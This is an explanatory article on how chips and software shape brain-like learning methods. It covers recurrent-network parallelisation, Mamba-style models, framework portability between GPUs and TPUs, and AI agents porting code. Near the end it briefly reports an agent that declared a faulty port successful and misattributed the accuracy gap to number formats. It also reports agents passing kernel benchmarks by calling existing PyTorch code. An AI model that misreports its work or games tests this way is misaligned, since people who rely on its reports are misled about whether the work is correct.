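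Training without backpropagation through time also reduces accuracy. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which presents a language model with a brain-inspired design, includes a preliminary test of this approach. The loss on English text rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05, depending on the version. The model could still handle language to some extent, but it lost the ability to match concepts between languages when translating. Its developers hadn't tuned the design for this kind of training.

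### Poor fit or weak learning

As with capsule networks, comparing the methods after the same number of examples shows whether a local rule learns less than backpropagation or only runs worse on GPUs.

The evidence suggests that layer-wise objectives do worse than backpropagation because they learn less from the same data, not because GPUs run them poorly. Wu et al. and Moon et al. gave their methods equal amounts of text, and the local rules still did worse while using operations that GPUs handle well. Wu et al. also divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let errors flow within each block but not between them. With the forward-forward objective, accuracy was 53% when every layer was its own block, 68% with four blocks, 76% with two and 79% with one. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%. Restricting errors to a single layer therefore accounts for most of the gap, and the forward-forward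 objective accounts for the rest. Feedback alignment takes about as much computation as backpropagation, so its failure on ImageNet in 2018 was also due to poor learning.

In networks of up to about seven layers, predictive coding learns roughly as well as backpropagation but takes longer to train. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) attributes this partly to the extensive work on optimizing backpropagation for CPUs and GPUs. PCX showed that predictive coding software could be improved, and Kerjan and colleagues cite a reformulation that simulates the settling more than 100 times faster. But settling already consists of dense multiplications with weights that the whole batch shares, which is the work GPUs do best. Predictive coding is slow mainly because it needs so many of these multiplications.

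Predictive coding did learn less in deeper networks, and Innocenti and colleagues argue that the cause may be independent of hardware. As networks get deeper, settling becomes more like finding the bottom of a long, narrow valley, which takes many small steps on any digital chip. The improvements of 2025 and 2026 came from better algorithms running on ordinary GPUs, so at least some of the earlier gap was due to a lack of research. Slow hardware may have contributed to that lack, because predictive coding is sensitive to its hyperparameters and, before PCX, a full search over them could take hours even for a small convolutional network.

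A machine that settled physically could avoid the extra multiplications, which is the best hardware argument for predictive coding and equilibrium propagation. However, Kerjan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the network they trained could run efficiently on such a machine.

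## Redesigning recurrent networks to run in parallel

Recurrence, like some other brain-like features, fits current chips badly, but it is the one that researchers have already brought back at scale. Some models with hundreds of billions of weights now have recurrent layers and run on ordinary GPUs. To achieve this, researchers had to change how the network updates its state, which made recurrence less brain-like.

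### Why an ordinary recurrent network leaves a GPU idle

A recurrent network keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and updates it with each new token. The two standard designs before transformers were the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014. Both multiply the old state by tables of weights and pass the results through functions that limit them to a fixed range. Because each step needs the result of the previous one, the chip can do very little work at a time. In the first section's training example, it had four inputs when it needed about 300.

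A transformer avoids this during training because the whole text is already available, so it can make all of attention's comparisons between tokens at once by dense matrix multiplication. But the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs to compare, and one twice as long has about 34 million. When the trained model generates text, it must also keep data on every earlier token, so its memory use grows with each token, while a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

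### Eight steps in three rounds

Whether a recurrence can run in parallel depends on the form of its update. Suppose that each step multiplies the state by one number and adds another, and that both numbers depend only on the input:

h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t)

Substituting one step into the next gives:

h(2) = a(2) × a(1) × h(0) + [a(2) × b(1) + b(2)]

Two steps combined are again a number times the old state, plus another number, so the program can merge them into one before it knows the state they start from. *Arcee* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the same rule for the recurrent layers it uses. *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025) explains that if a chip merges all neighboring pairs at the same time, the sequence becomes half as long. Repeating this is called a parallel scan, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

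For example, let the state start at 0, let a be 0.5 at every step, and let the eight values of b be 64, 32, 0, 0, 16, 0, 0 and 8. One version of the scan works like this:

1. Merge each step with the one before it.
2. Merge each result with the result two places before it.
3. Merge each result with the result four places before it.

| Step | b | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
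| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Step 8 starts with the value 8. Round 1 adds half of step 7's 0, which leaves it at 8. Round 2 adds a quarter of step 6's 8, which makes 10, and round 3 adds a sixteenth of step 4's 16, which makes 11. Working through the steps one at a time gives the same eight states.

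A text of 4,096 tokens takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. The scan does more arithmetic, with 17 merges instead of eight simple updates for eight tokens, but a GPU has spare capacity for the extra work.

The scan works only if the update is linear in the state. If a step squares the state or passes it through a squashing function, two merged steps no longer have the same form as one, and the formula gets longer with every merge. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a linear leak, but its reset depends on whether the potential has reached the threshold, so a designer who wanted to use the scan would have to remove the reset.

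The numbers in the state also have to be nearly independent of each other. If a state has 1,000 numbers and each can affect every other, a is a 1,000 × 1,000 table. Merging two of these tables takes a billion multiplications, compared with a million for running one step. Most designs therefore use a diagonal table, in which each number in the state decays on its own, and the numbers influence one another only in the layers above and below.

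### S4 and Mamba

State-space models are recurrent networks with this kind of linear update. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced S4, the best-known early one, in a 2022 paper. S4 uses the same factors at every step, which simplifies training. With a factor of 0.5, the state is the current input, plus half the previous one, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. This is a convolution, a fixed pattern of weights that slides along the sequence, and GPUs already computed convolutions efficiently. S4 trains as a convolution and switches to the recurrence when it generates one token at a time.

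Fixed factors treat every token alike, which is bad for language. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tested this with a task in which the network must copy certain tokens that lie at random places among filler. A network with S4 layers got 18.3% right. When the factors could depend on the current token, accuracy rose to 97.0%. In the simplest case, the update becomes:

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × input

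Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. For a filler word such as "um", g can be close to 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged. The formula for g can be nonlinear because the scan only requires the update to be linear in the state.

Mamba can't use the convolution because its factors change from token to token, so it uses a scan. A straightforward program for the scan would be slow because the state has 16 numbers for each input number, and storing the states for every token would mean moving 16 times as much data. Gu and Dao wrote a custom kernel that loads the compact parameters into the chip's fast memory, computes the factors and runs the scan there, and sends only the outputs back to main memory. During the backward pass, the kernel recomputes the states instead of storing them. Mamba ran up to three times as fast on an A100 as earlier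 methods of this kind, and its recurrent layer needed no more memory than a well-optimized attention layer.

### Mamba-2 turns the recurrence into matrix multiplication

Mamba's scan still didn't use the matrix cores that provide most of a GPU's speed. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) simplified the recurrence further so that it could run on those cores. In the resulting model, Mamba-2, each group of 64 or 128 channels, called a head, shares one decay factor per token.

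The eight-step example shows why this helps. If the program splits the steps into two chunks of four, the states in the first chunk are weighted sums of the inputs, and the weights form a table:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| State 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the inputs 64, 32, 0 and 0 gives 64, 64, 32 and 16. At the same time, the chip can multiply the same table by the second chunk's inputs, 16, 0, 0 and 8, as if that chunk started from zero. This gives 16, 8, 4 and 10. The first chunk's final state of 16 fades to 8, 4, 2 and 1 over the next four steps. Adding these to the second chunk's results gives the right answers, 24, 12, 6 and 11.

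In Mamba-2, each weight in the table also includes a score for how well two tokens match, so the layer does something close to attention inside each chunk. Only the final state passes from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens needs a scan over 64 chunks.

The new layer was 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast kernel for ordinary attention, at 2,048 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,384. But Dao and Gu warn that a whole Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a transformer on short texts, because Mamba-2 also replaces the half of a transformer's layers that are plain matrix multiplications, which GPUs run extremely well.

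They also say the new form slightly reduces expressive power to make training faster. *TIDES* (2026), a paper from outside the project, also attributes the changes to hardware efficiency. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains the loss of expressive power geometrically. If a head's state is pictured as an arrow, Mamba-2 can shorten the arrow but can't turn it without new input.

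### Mamba-3 and the cost of generating text

The matrix form speeds up training and reading, where the chip processes many tokens at once. It doesn't speed up writing, because each new token depends on the one before. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mamba-3* that, when writing, Mamba does about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, less than 1% of what an H100 needs to run at full capacity. Larger batches don't raise this ratio, because each text has its own state, which the chip must read and rewrite at every step. This is a milder form of the problem described in the first section, where each copy has its own weights.

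Mamba-3 uses the idle arithmetic units by feeding four inputs into each state update instead of one. The state stays the same size, so the chip moves little more data, but it does up to four times as much arithmetic. At a common setting, one generation step took 0.179 milliseconds instead of 0.156, but the model predicted text better.

Mamba-3 also restores the complex numbers that S4 used in its state and Mamba dropped. They let the state rotate, whereas Mamba and Mamba-2 can only shrink it. A network that can only shrink its state struggles with parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Rotation makes the task easy, since the state can make a half turn at every 1. Mamba-3 solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. The rotation added little computing time because Lahoti and colleagues could reuse a trick from transformers for encoding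 token positions.

### RWKV, xLSTM and fast weights

Other groups arrived at similar designs from different starting points. RWKV began as an approximation to attention, and Gu and Dao describe the core of its early version as a linear recurrence with fixed rates. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the seventh version, which is meant to have a more expressive state update, as the title indicates.

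xLSTM is a modern revision of the LSTM with two kinds of recurrent unit. According to Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, one kind has a linear update that can run in parallel. The other keeps a nonlinear update and runs one step at a time, so it has to stay small or training becomes too expensive. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) reports quality comparable to other models with about 7 billion weights, and faster generation than models built on Llama or Mamba.

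A third family, linear attention, is interesting for a different reason. In Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes, the state is a small table of weights that the network rewrites as it reads:

1. Compute a key and a value for the current token.
2. Fade the columns of the table, each at its own rate.
3. Multiply the table by the key to get a predicted value.
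4. Change the table by the prediction error times the key.

This is nearly the error-times-input rule that trained unit A in the first section. The network therefore learns by a local rule while it runs, as brain-like algorithms are supposed to. But what it learns is lost when the text ends, and backpropagation still trains the ordinary weights. The new table is a linear function of the old one, which allows fast training.

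### Nonlinear recurrence by repeated guessing

Some researchers have tried to keep the nonlinear update and parallelize it anyway. They guess all the states at once and improve the guess, using Newton's method for solving equations. As an example, take a network whose new state is 1 plus a quarter of the old state squared, starting from 0. A parallel program would go like this:

1. Guess that every state is 1.
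2. At each step, replace the curve with the straight line that touches it at the guess. Here, that line is 0.75 + 0.5 × old state.
3. The straight lines form a linear recurrence, so solve it with a scan.
4. Use the answers as new guesses and repeat.

| Step | True state | First guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.3906 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.3906 |
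| 4 | 1.4835 | 1 | 1.4375 | 1.4834 |

Danieli and colleagues at Apple used this method to train LSTM- and GRU-style language models with 7 billion weights. Three rounds were enough for all their networks, and the backward pass needs only one scan because it is already linear. Their program ran up to 665 times as fast as simple step-by-step execution. With everything in one custom kernel, the GRU-style layer was about 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's layer on 512 tokens.

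They still had to simplify the networks, because each scan in Newton's method has the same cubic cost as before. They kept the nonlinearity but made the state tables diagonal, so no unit in the state directly affects another. (Each unit in their LSTM has two numbers, which can affect each other.)

The method also depends on how the network behaves. In the worst case it takes as many rounds as there are tokens, so it saves no time. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) found that it converges in a few rounds as long as the dynamics are predictable, meaning roughly that small differences in the state fade instead of growing. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that it can diverge on unstable systems. On real chips, the running time doesn't always grow logarithmically with sequence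 length, as it does in theory. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, describes a tiny GRU that ran up to 20 times faster in parallel over 10,000 steps, but notes that the running time often grows in proportion to the length.

### Speed and quality against transformers

Lahoti and colleagues timed their kernels against Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer, running on vLLM, a standard program for serving language models. These are the times for the one-input version of Mamba-3, divided by the transformer's:

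| Length in tokens | Reading the prompt | Reading and generating |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.96 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 1.93 | 0.60 |
| 16,384 | 1.33 | 0.14 |

Mamba-3 takes about twice as long to read a short prompt, but about a seventh of the time to read and write at the longest length. Reading a prompt is the same computation as the forward half of training, so the recurrent design is still slower on a GPU at ordinary training lengths. Its advantage comes almost entirely from generating long texts.

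The fairest comparisons of quality use networks with the same number of weights, trained on the same text. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better. The rows use different data, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Trained by | Weights | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and Gu | 2.7 billion | 6.13 | 6.09 | 5.95 (Mamba-2 with 6 attention layers out of 64) |
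| Lahoti and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.47 | 10.24 (Mamba-3 with four inputs) |
| Danieli and colleagues | 7 billion | 9.55 | 8.62 | 9.16 (parallel LSTM) |

In the first two rows, the transformer and Mamba-2 are within 1% of each other. On a set of standard tests, the models in the first row both averaged 60.2%. In Mamba's original results, it averaged 63.3% against 59.1% for Pythia, a transformer of the same size, but Pythia was a weaker baseline. The gap in the third row is larger, but all of those models were poor, scoring between 23% and 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25%. Designers of recurrent networks ran all three comparisons, and they may have tuned their own designs more carefully than the transformer.

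Recurrent models are worse than transformers at retrieving information from earlier in a text. Their fixed-size state can't hold everything in a long text, while a transformer can go back to any earlier token. On one test of extracting facts from documents, Lahoti and colleagues measured 58.4% for the transformer and 23.4% for the one-input Mamba-3. A version with attention in place of one in six recurrent layers scored 65.9%.

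### Large models that mix the two

A few attention layers fix most of this weakness. Dao and Gu varied the number in a 48-layer model with 350 million weights. Pure Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 8.60 and the transformer 8.68. One attention layer brought Mamba-2 down to 8.38, and six brought it to 8.26, the best result. With 24, it rose back to 8.50.

The company AI21 Labs released Jamba, an early large model with this mixture, in 2024, and more companies followed in 2025. Lahoti and colleagues cite hybrids with recurrent or linear-attention layers from Kimi, NVIDIA, Tencent and Qwen. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is the best documented. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), its models consist mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers in between. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compare generation throughput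 with that of other open models:

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | NVIDIA's throughput claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 30 billion | 3 billion | 3.3 times Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2.2 times GPT-OSS-20B |
| Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | Up to 2.2 times GPT-OSS-120B |
| Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 5 times other leading open models |

According to NVIDIA's own measurements, Ultra is as accurate as the slower models it was compared with, and Super is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B on many tasks. Recurrence explains only part of the speed gain, because the models also use low-precision numbers and speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little compute and then checks them together. The figures don't show how fast a pure transformer with the same refinements would be.

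The recurrent layers also add new overhead. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on the next generation, attributes part of the speed to a state that stays the same size as the conversation grows. But when the model checks a group of drafted tokens, the number it will accept isn't known in advance, so it has to write out the state after each one. These writes are a large part of the cost of serving each user, and NVIDIA developed ReplaySSM to reduce them.

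### Two readings of the comeback

On an optimistic reading, people can design their way around lock-in. Two researchers built Mamba and wrote their own kernel to run it on chips that NVIDIA had designed around other workloads. Less than three years later, NVIDIA released a 550-billion-weight model that uses Mamba's successor. No one had to build a new chip or persuade a chip maker first. The obstacle in this case was that nobody had yet put the update rule in a form that suited existing chips. Once somebody did, investment and software support followed fairly quickly.

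On the other reading, hardware determined which kind of recurrence survived. S4 used a structured matrix of complex numbers. Mamba reduced it to a diagonal of real numbers, and Mamba-2 to a single number per head. Each change made the program faster by restricting what the recurrence could do. Danieli and colleagues write that the linear update is "dictated by necessity rather than choice". Even then, recurrent layers reached large models mostly in combination with attention, and in equal-sized comparisons they usually came out about level.

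The second reading is historically accurate, but it matters for the quality of AI only if the discarded parts were useful. The evidence so far suggests that the nonlinearity did little to help predict text. ParaRNN restored it, and both of its networks solved parity, which Mamba-2 could not. But its language models had higher perplexity than Mamba-2 models of the same size. Mamba-3 later solved parity with a linear update, so the task doesn't require nonlinearity.

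This doesn't settle the matter for brain-like algorithms, because the units of ParaRNN's state did not interact with one another. Neurons in the cortex continuously excite and inhibit one another, and a network like that needs both nonlinearity and mixing. Such a network is the hardest case for all the methods above, since merging steps takes a lot of computation and Newton's method may not converge if the activity is unstable. None of these projects tried one in a large language model. ParaRNN's kernel also accepts small blocks of interacting units, which would take more computation than a diagonal table but far less than a full one.

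Researchers could use existing hardware to test whether mixing helps. They could train small recurrent networks with diagonal, block and full tables on the same number of examples, running the full version step by step if necessary. If the full version learned no more from the same text, adapting recurrent networks to the chips would have done them little harm. If it learned a lot more and the gap grew with network size, that would be much stronger evidence for a hardware lottery than anything in the Mamba series.

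## Moving a method between software frameworks and chips

Mamba ran fast on GPUs partly because its inventors could write their own kernel. Most researchers can't, so the speed of an unusual method depends on software that other people wrote for other methods. That software also differs between chips, so a method that runs well on an NVIDIA GPU may run very slowly on a Google TPU, or not at all.

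### From a line of Python to the chip

A researcher usually writes a network in a framework, a programming library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Several layers of software then turn the program into work for the chip:

1. The framework breaks each line into basic operations, such as multiplying two tables, and looks for a kernel that does each one on the chip in use.
2. A compiler can merge neighboring operations into one larger kernel.
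3. The driver, which comes from the chip's maker, loads the kernels onto the chip, reserves memory and starts them.

Merging operations into one kernel reduces memory traffic. Suppose a method applies five simple operations in a row to a table of 1 billion bytes. If they run separately, each one reads the table from main memory and writes it back, which moves 10 billion bytes in total and takes about 10 milliseconds on the RTX 4090. A merged kernel reads and writes the table once, which takes 2 milliseconds. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) report in *TorchTPU* that Google's new system for running PyTorch on TPUs is 50% to over 100% faster when it merges operations on the fly than when it runs them one by one.

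An unusual operation may get none of these benefits. If nobody has written a kernel for it on that chip, the program either stops with an error or copies the data to the CPU, runs the operation there and copies the result back. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) point out in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* that PyTorch/XLA, Google's older system for TPUs, may move the work to the CPU without warning. A researcher can instead build the operation from existing ones, but then the chip may spend most of its time moving data, as Barham and Isard found with capsule networks.

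Arrays that change size also cause problems, because compilers like Google's XLA build kernels for arrays of one fixed size. A sparse network has a different number of active units for each input, so if the program packs them into a compact array, the compiler may have to build new kernels at every step. Padding the array to a fixed size avoids this but brings back some of the computation that the method is designed to skip.

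### What CUDA provides

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. It includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, debugging and profiling tools, and libraries of tuned kernels for dense and sparse matrices, neural-network layers and communication between GPUs. CUDA programs generally keep working on newer NVIDIA chips, so researchers' published code stays useful for years.

A rival first has to match the existing software libraries. TorchTPU, Google's new system, supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). Google started the project in mid-2025 with help from Meta, where PyTorch began, and released the code in October 2026. The work took more than a year, even though the two companies are among the richest in the industry and Google already had a mature compiler for its TPU chip.

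Existing code's dependence on NVIDIA is harder to remove. According to UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips*, an estimated 85% of AI applications use PyTorch, and its developers first designed many of its features for NVIDIA GPUs. Research programs often call NVIDIA's tools by name and stop running if those tools are missing. Expertise is also scarce. *CUDABench* (2026) describes kernel writing as slow work that requires substantial knowledge of parallel programming, memory and GPU design. Most people with that knowledge learned it on NVIDIA's chips.

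AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm. Its kernel language deliberately resembles CUDA's so that tools can translate much of the existing code, but translation doesn't tune a kernel for the new chip.

### The 2023 portability study

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much all this hinders researchers. They listed every function in PyTorch (2,898), TensorFlow (2,718) and JAX (1,091), and ranked the functions by how often they appear in a large collection of Python files from GitHub. From each framework they took the 20 most common functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After they dropped functions they couldn't test, 63 to 65 per framework remained.

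For each function they adapted the framework's own tests by hand and ran them on one NVIDIA T4 GPU and one third-generation TPU. A function failed partially if only some of its tests failed:

| Framework | Chip | Failed completely | Failed partially | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | GPU | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| JAX | TPU | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| PyTorch | GPU | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| PyTorch | TPU | 17% | 27% | 57% |
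| TensorFlow | GPU | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| TensorFlow | TPU | 14% | 15% | 71% |

Twenty-two percent of TensorFlow functions failed at least partly on the GPU, as did 44% of PyTorch functions on the TPU. Even among PyTorch's 20 most common functions, 46% failed on the TPU. The most common cause across the frameworks was a missing kernel for the operation or for that type of input.

All 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU were slower on the TPU, and 81.4% were more than ten times slower. Finding the sorted order of a list's elements took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Convolution, a common operation in image networks, took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU.

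But 91.8% of the JAX functions were faster on the TPU. Google built JAX around the TPU's compiler, whereas PyTorch got its TPU support later through a separate library. The JAX result shows that the chip could run a wide range of functions well, so PyTorch's failures were mostly software problems, which a company can fix if it wants to.

The percentages deserve less weight. The 44% is based on 63 functions, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. Some tests failed only because the TPU's number format is less precise. Each function ran briefly and on its own, so compiling and copying data took up a larger share of the time than in a real training run. That overhead may account for much of the 948 milliseconds. The sample even includes torch.cuda, PyTorch's interface to NVIDIA's chips. Mince and colleagues couldn't explain the speed differences in depth, partly because CUDA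 isn't fully open source. They tested PyTorch 1.12, now several years old.

### What has changed since

PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, has a built-in compiler that captures a model and merges its operations. The speedup for unusual networks varies a lot, as it did among the spiking-network libraries.

The biggest change for TPUs is TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch on them. Simpson blames PyTorch/XLA's problems on long compile times, intrusive changes to users' code and the lack of PyTorch's normal step-by-step mode. With TorchTPU, a developer should need to change only one word in the program, from "cuda" to "tpu", although Simpson says the program won't reach peak speed with this change alone. According to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026), training an 8-billion-weight language model used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical capacity,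 and Meta already uses TorchTPU for some important workloads.

Sun and colleagues provide an independent test. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, on an NVIDIA L4, a small data-center GPU, and then on one TPU chip with each of Google's two systems:

| Setup | Training time | Cost per run | Share of time the TPU was busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 GPU | 3.68 hours | $3.14 | |
| TPU with PyTorch/XLA | 2.44 hours | | 11% |
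| TPU with TorchTPU | 1.98 hours | $2.37 | 88% |

The two TPU runs used different versions of PyTorch, so TorchTPU may not account for all of the improvement. Still, PyTorch on a TPU was 1.86 times as fast as on this GPU, in contrast to the slowdowns of 2023.

Most of this progress is for models that people already use. Google's team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, run on TorchTPU. But popular models are very similar inside. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark for kernel writing, reports that kernels from 47 model designs are enough to rebuild 472 of the 499 designs in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A new sparse or recurrent method could need an operation that none of these designs use.

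Support for other chips is uneven. *Meganeura* (2026) describes a system that trains networks through Vulkan and Metal, general graphics interfaces that together work on chips from many makers. It reports matching PyTorch on AMD hardware, which is encouraging for portable software, but it tested only five workloads. Its four test machines ran four different versions of PyTorch, because each chip maker's releases lag by a different amount.

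Newer kernel languages reduce the rewriting. TorchTPU accepts kernels in Helion, a language from the PyTorch project that also targets GPUs, and in Pallas, which comes from JAX. But the kernel layer is still specific to TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026), and a kernel in plain CUDA, like Mamba's, would need a rewrite. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 study on current versions, so there is no newer failure rate to compare with the 44%.

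### Estimating the cost of a port

A team can estimate what a move to another chip will cost before it commits much money:

1. Run the method on the original chip. List its operations and how long each takes, and save the loss curve and final score.
2. Run the unchanged program on the new chip. Note which operations fail, which ones run on the CPU, and how often the compiler restarts.
3. Time the remaining operations on both chips, at the sizes the method really uses. Compare each time with the roofline estimate. A large gap means that a better kernel would help, and a small one means that only a change to the method would.
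4. Estimate the engineering time for each missing or slow kernel, including tests.
5. Write the kernel that would save the most time, then measure the whole program again, both its speed and its results.

Here is an invented example, in milliseconds per training step:

| Operation | Old chip | New chip, first run | New chip, after writing one kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix multiplication | 70 | 50 | 50 |
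| Other standard operations | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| The method's own operation | 10 | 400 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 475 | 90 |

An operation that took up a tenth of the running time on the old chip makes the port look hopeless because it runs slowly on the new one, but writing a kernel for it turns the port into a 10% gain. If the two chips cost the same per hour and the kernel takes a month of an engineer's time at $20,000, it pays for itself once the team has spent about $200,000 on computing. A company that trains models constantly would soon spend that much, but a researcher testing a new learning rule probably never would, and would stay on the old chip.

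The last step needs care because different chips round numbers differently, so their results never match exactly. Sun and colleagues paused a port when the loss on the two chips differed by more than 5%, or the score by more than 1%. This rule and a check on the loss trend stopped their ports seven times, but six of those were false alarms. In one case, the TPU's loss was 7% better than the GPU's. Running the original several times with different random seeds would help show how much the results normally vary.

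### Whether coding agents reduce the cost

If AI agents can port programs and write kernels, much of this engineering work should disappear, along with a large part of the tooling lock-in. There is some evidence for this. Sun and colleagues cite Google's report that its agents moved TensorFlow models to JAX 6.4 to 8 times as fast as people did. In their own study, they asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, to move ten PyTorch research projects from an L4 GPU to a TPU, mainly through PyTorch/XLA.

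Eight of the ten ports preserved the original result, or at least matched what the original code achieved on the GPU. The median port used $9.74 of tokens and 1.88 hours of the agent's time, and people stepped in 2.4 times per project on average. Only three of the ports were both faster and cheaper than the GPU. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures raised no error. The most common cause was repeated recompiling and similar delays, which could make a training step tens of times slower while the program appeared to work.

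The two unsuccessful projects are the most interesting ones for brain-like methods because both change a model's weights in unusual ways. BiLLM, which shrinks the weights to about one bit each, never completed a run. CoFi, which removes parts of a network, chose a smaller network on the TPU than on the GPU and scored 79.2% instead of 82.6%. Two cases prove little, but the ports in this study were also easier than a typical port of a new method would be. The researchers drew the ten projects from a group in which they expected no serious obstacles, and they told the agent to give up if it met a CUDA kernel that the TPU couldn't support.

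A faulty port can make a method look worse than it is. In one case, the agent moved a fine-tuning method called LoRA+ to four TPU chips and reported success, but accuracy was 84.89% instead of 86.53%. The program limits the size of each weight change, and on four chips it applied the limit before averaging the chips' results instead of afterward. Suppose two chips compute changes of 3 and −1 and the limit is 1. Averaging first gives 1, which is within the limit. Limiting first gives 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the weight doesn't change. When the researchers asked about the gap in accuracy, the agent attributed it to the TPU's number format, but a run on a single chip with the same format had matched the GPU.

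The researchers noticed the bug because they could compare their result with a published LoRA+ score and a GPU run. With a new learning rule that had neither, a similar bug would look like evidence that the rule learns poorly.

Writing new kernels is a harder test. *FastKernels* gave 384 tasks to five agents, which spent a total of 6,900 hours on them. Individual kernels became 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast, but whole models became at most 1.25 times as fast. Some of that drop is unavoidable. If an operation takes a fifth of a model's running time, even an infinitely fast kernel can't make the model more than 1.25 times as fast. More worryingly, only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Another benchmark, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), found that agents approach the speed of hand-written kernels on simple jobs but sometimes pass the tests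 by calling PyTorch's existing code. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, got 84.8% of its answers right but used the required kernel language in only 43.8%.

Existing PyTorch code won't help with an operation that PyTorch doesn't have, so these scores probably overstate what agents can do for an unusual method. However, the usual test of correctness is easy to set up for a new operation. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) explains that KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, compares a kernel's output with PyTorch's. A researcher who has a slow but correct version of a new operation can compare against that instead, and let an agent search for a faster version overnight. Somebody still has to check the resulting kernel, because it may be wrong on inputs that weren't tested.

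Agents have therefore made it easy to try an ordinary model on another chip. They probably also shorten the work on a new kernel, but nobody has measured by how much for brain-like methods. The kernel benchmarks date from the spring and summer of 2026, and newer agents may already do better.

### Who owns the software

No chip maker controls PyTorch, which Meta handed to the Linux Foundation in 2022. But NVIDIA owns CUDA, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and would not require NVIDIA hardware.

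A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026). The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that commenters worry NVIDIA could keep the site open but make its models run fastest on NVIDIA chips. This seems the more realistic risk, since tuning for a rival's chip takes constant work and NVIDIA would have little reason to pay for it.

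The deal hasn't closed. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, the US Justice Department has asked whether it would give NVIDIA control of a basic distribution point for AI, and has also examined NVIDIA's purchases of two makers of software for running AI and supercomputing jobs. Such inquiries often end without action. Huang, who made the promises, resigned in November and no longer runs the company, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). In early December, *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, subject to approval by regulators.

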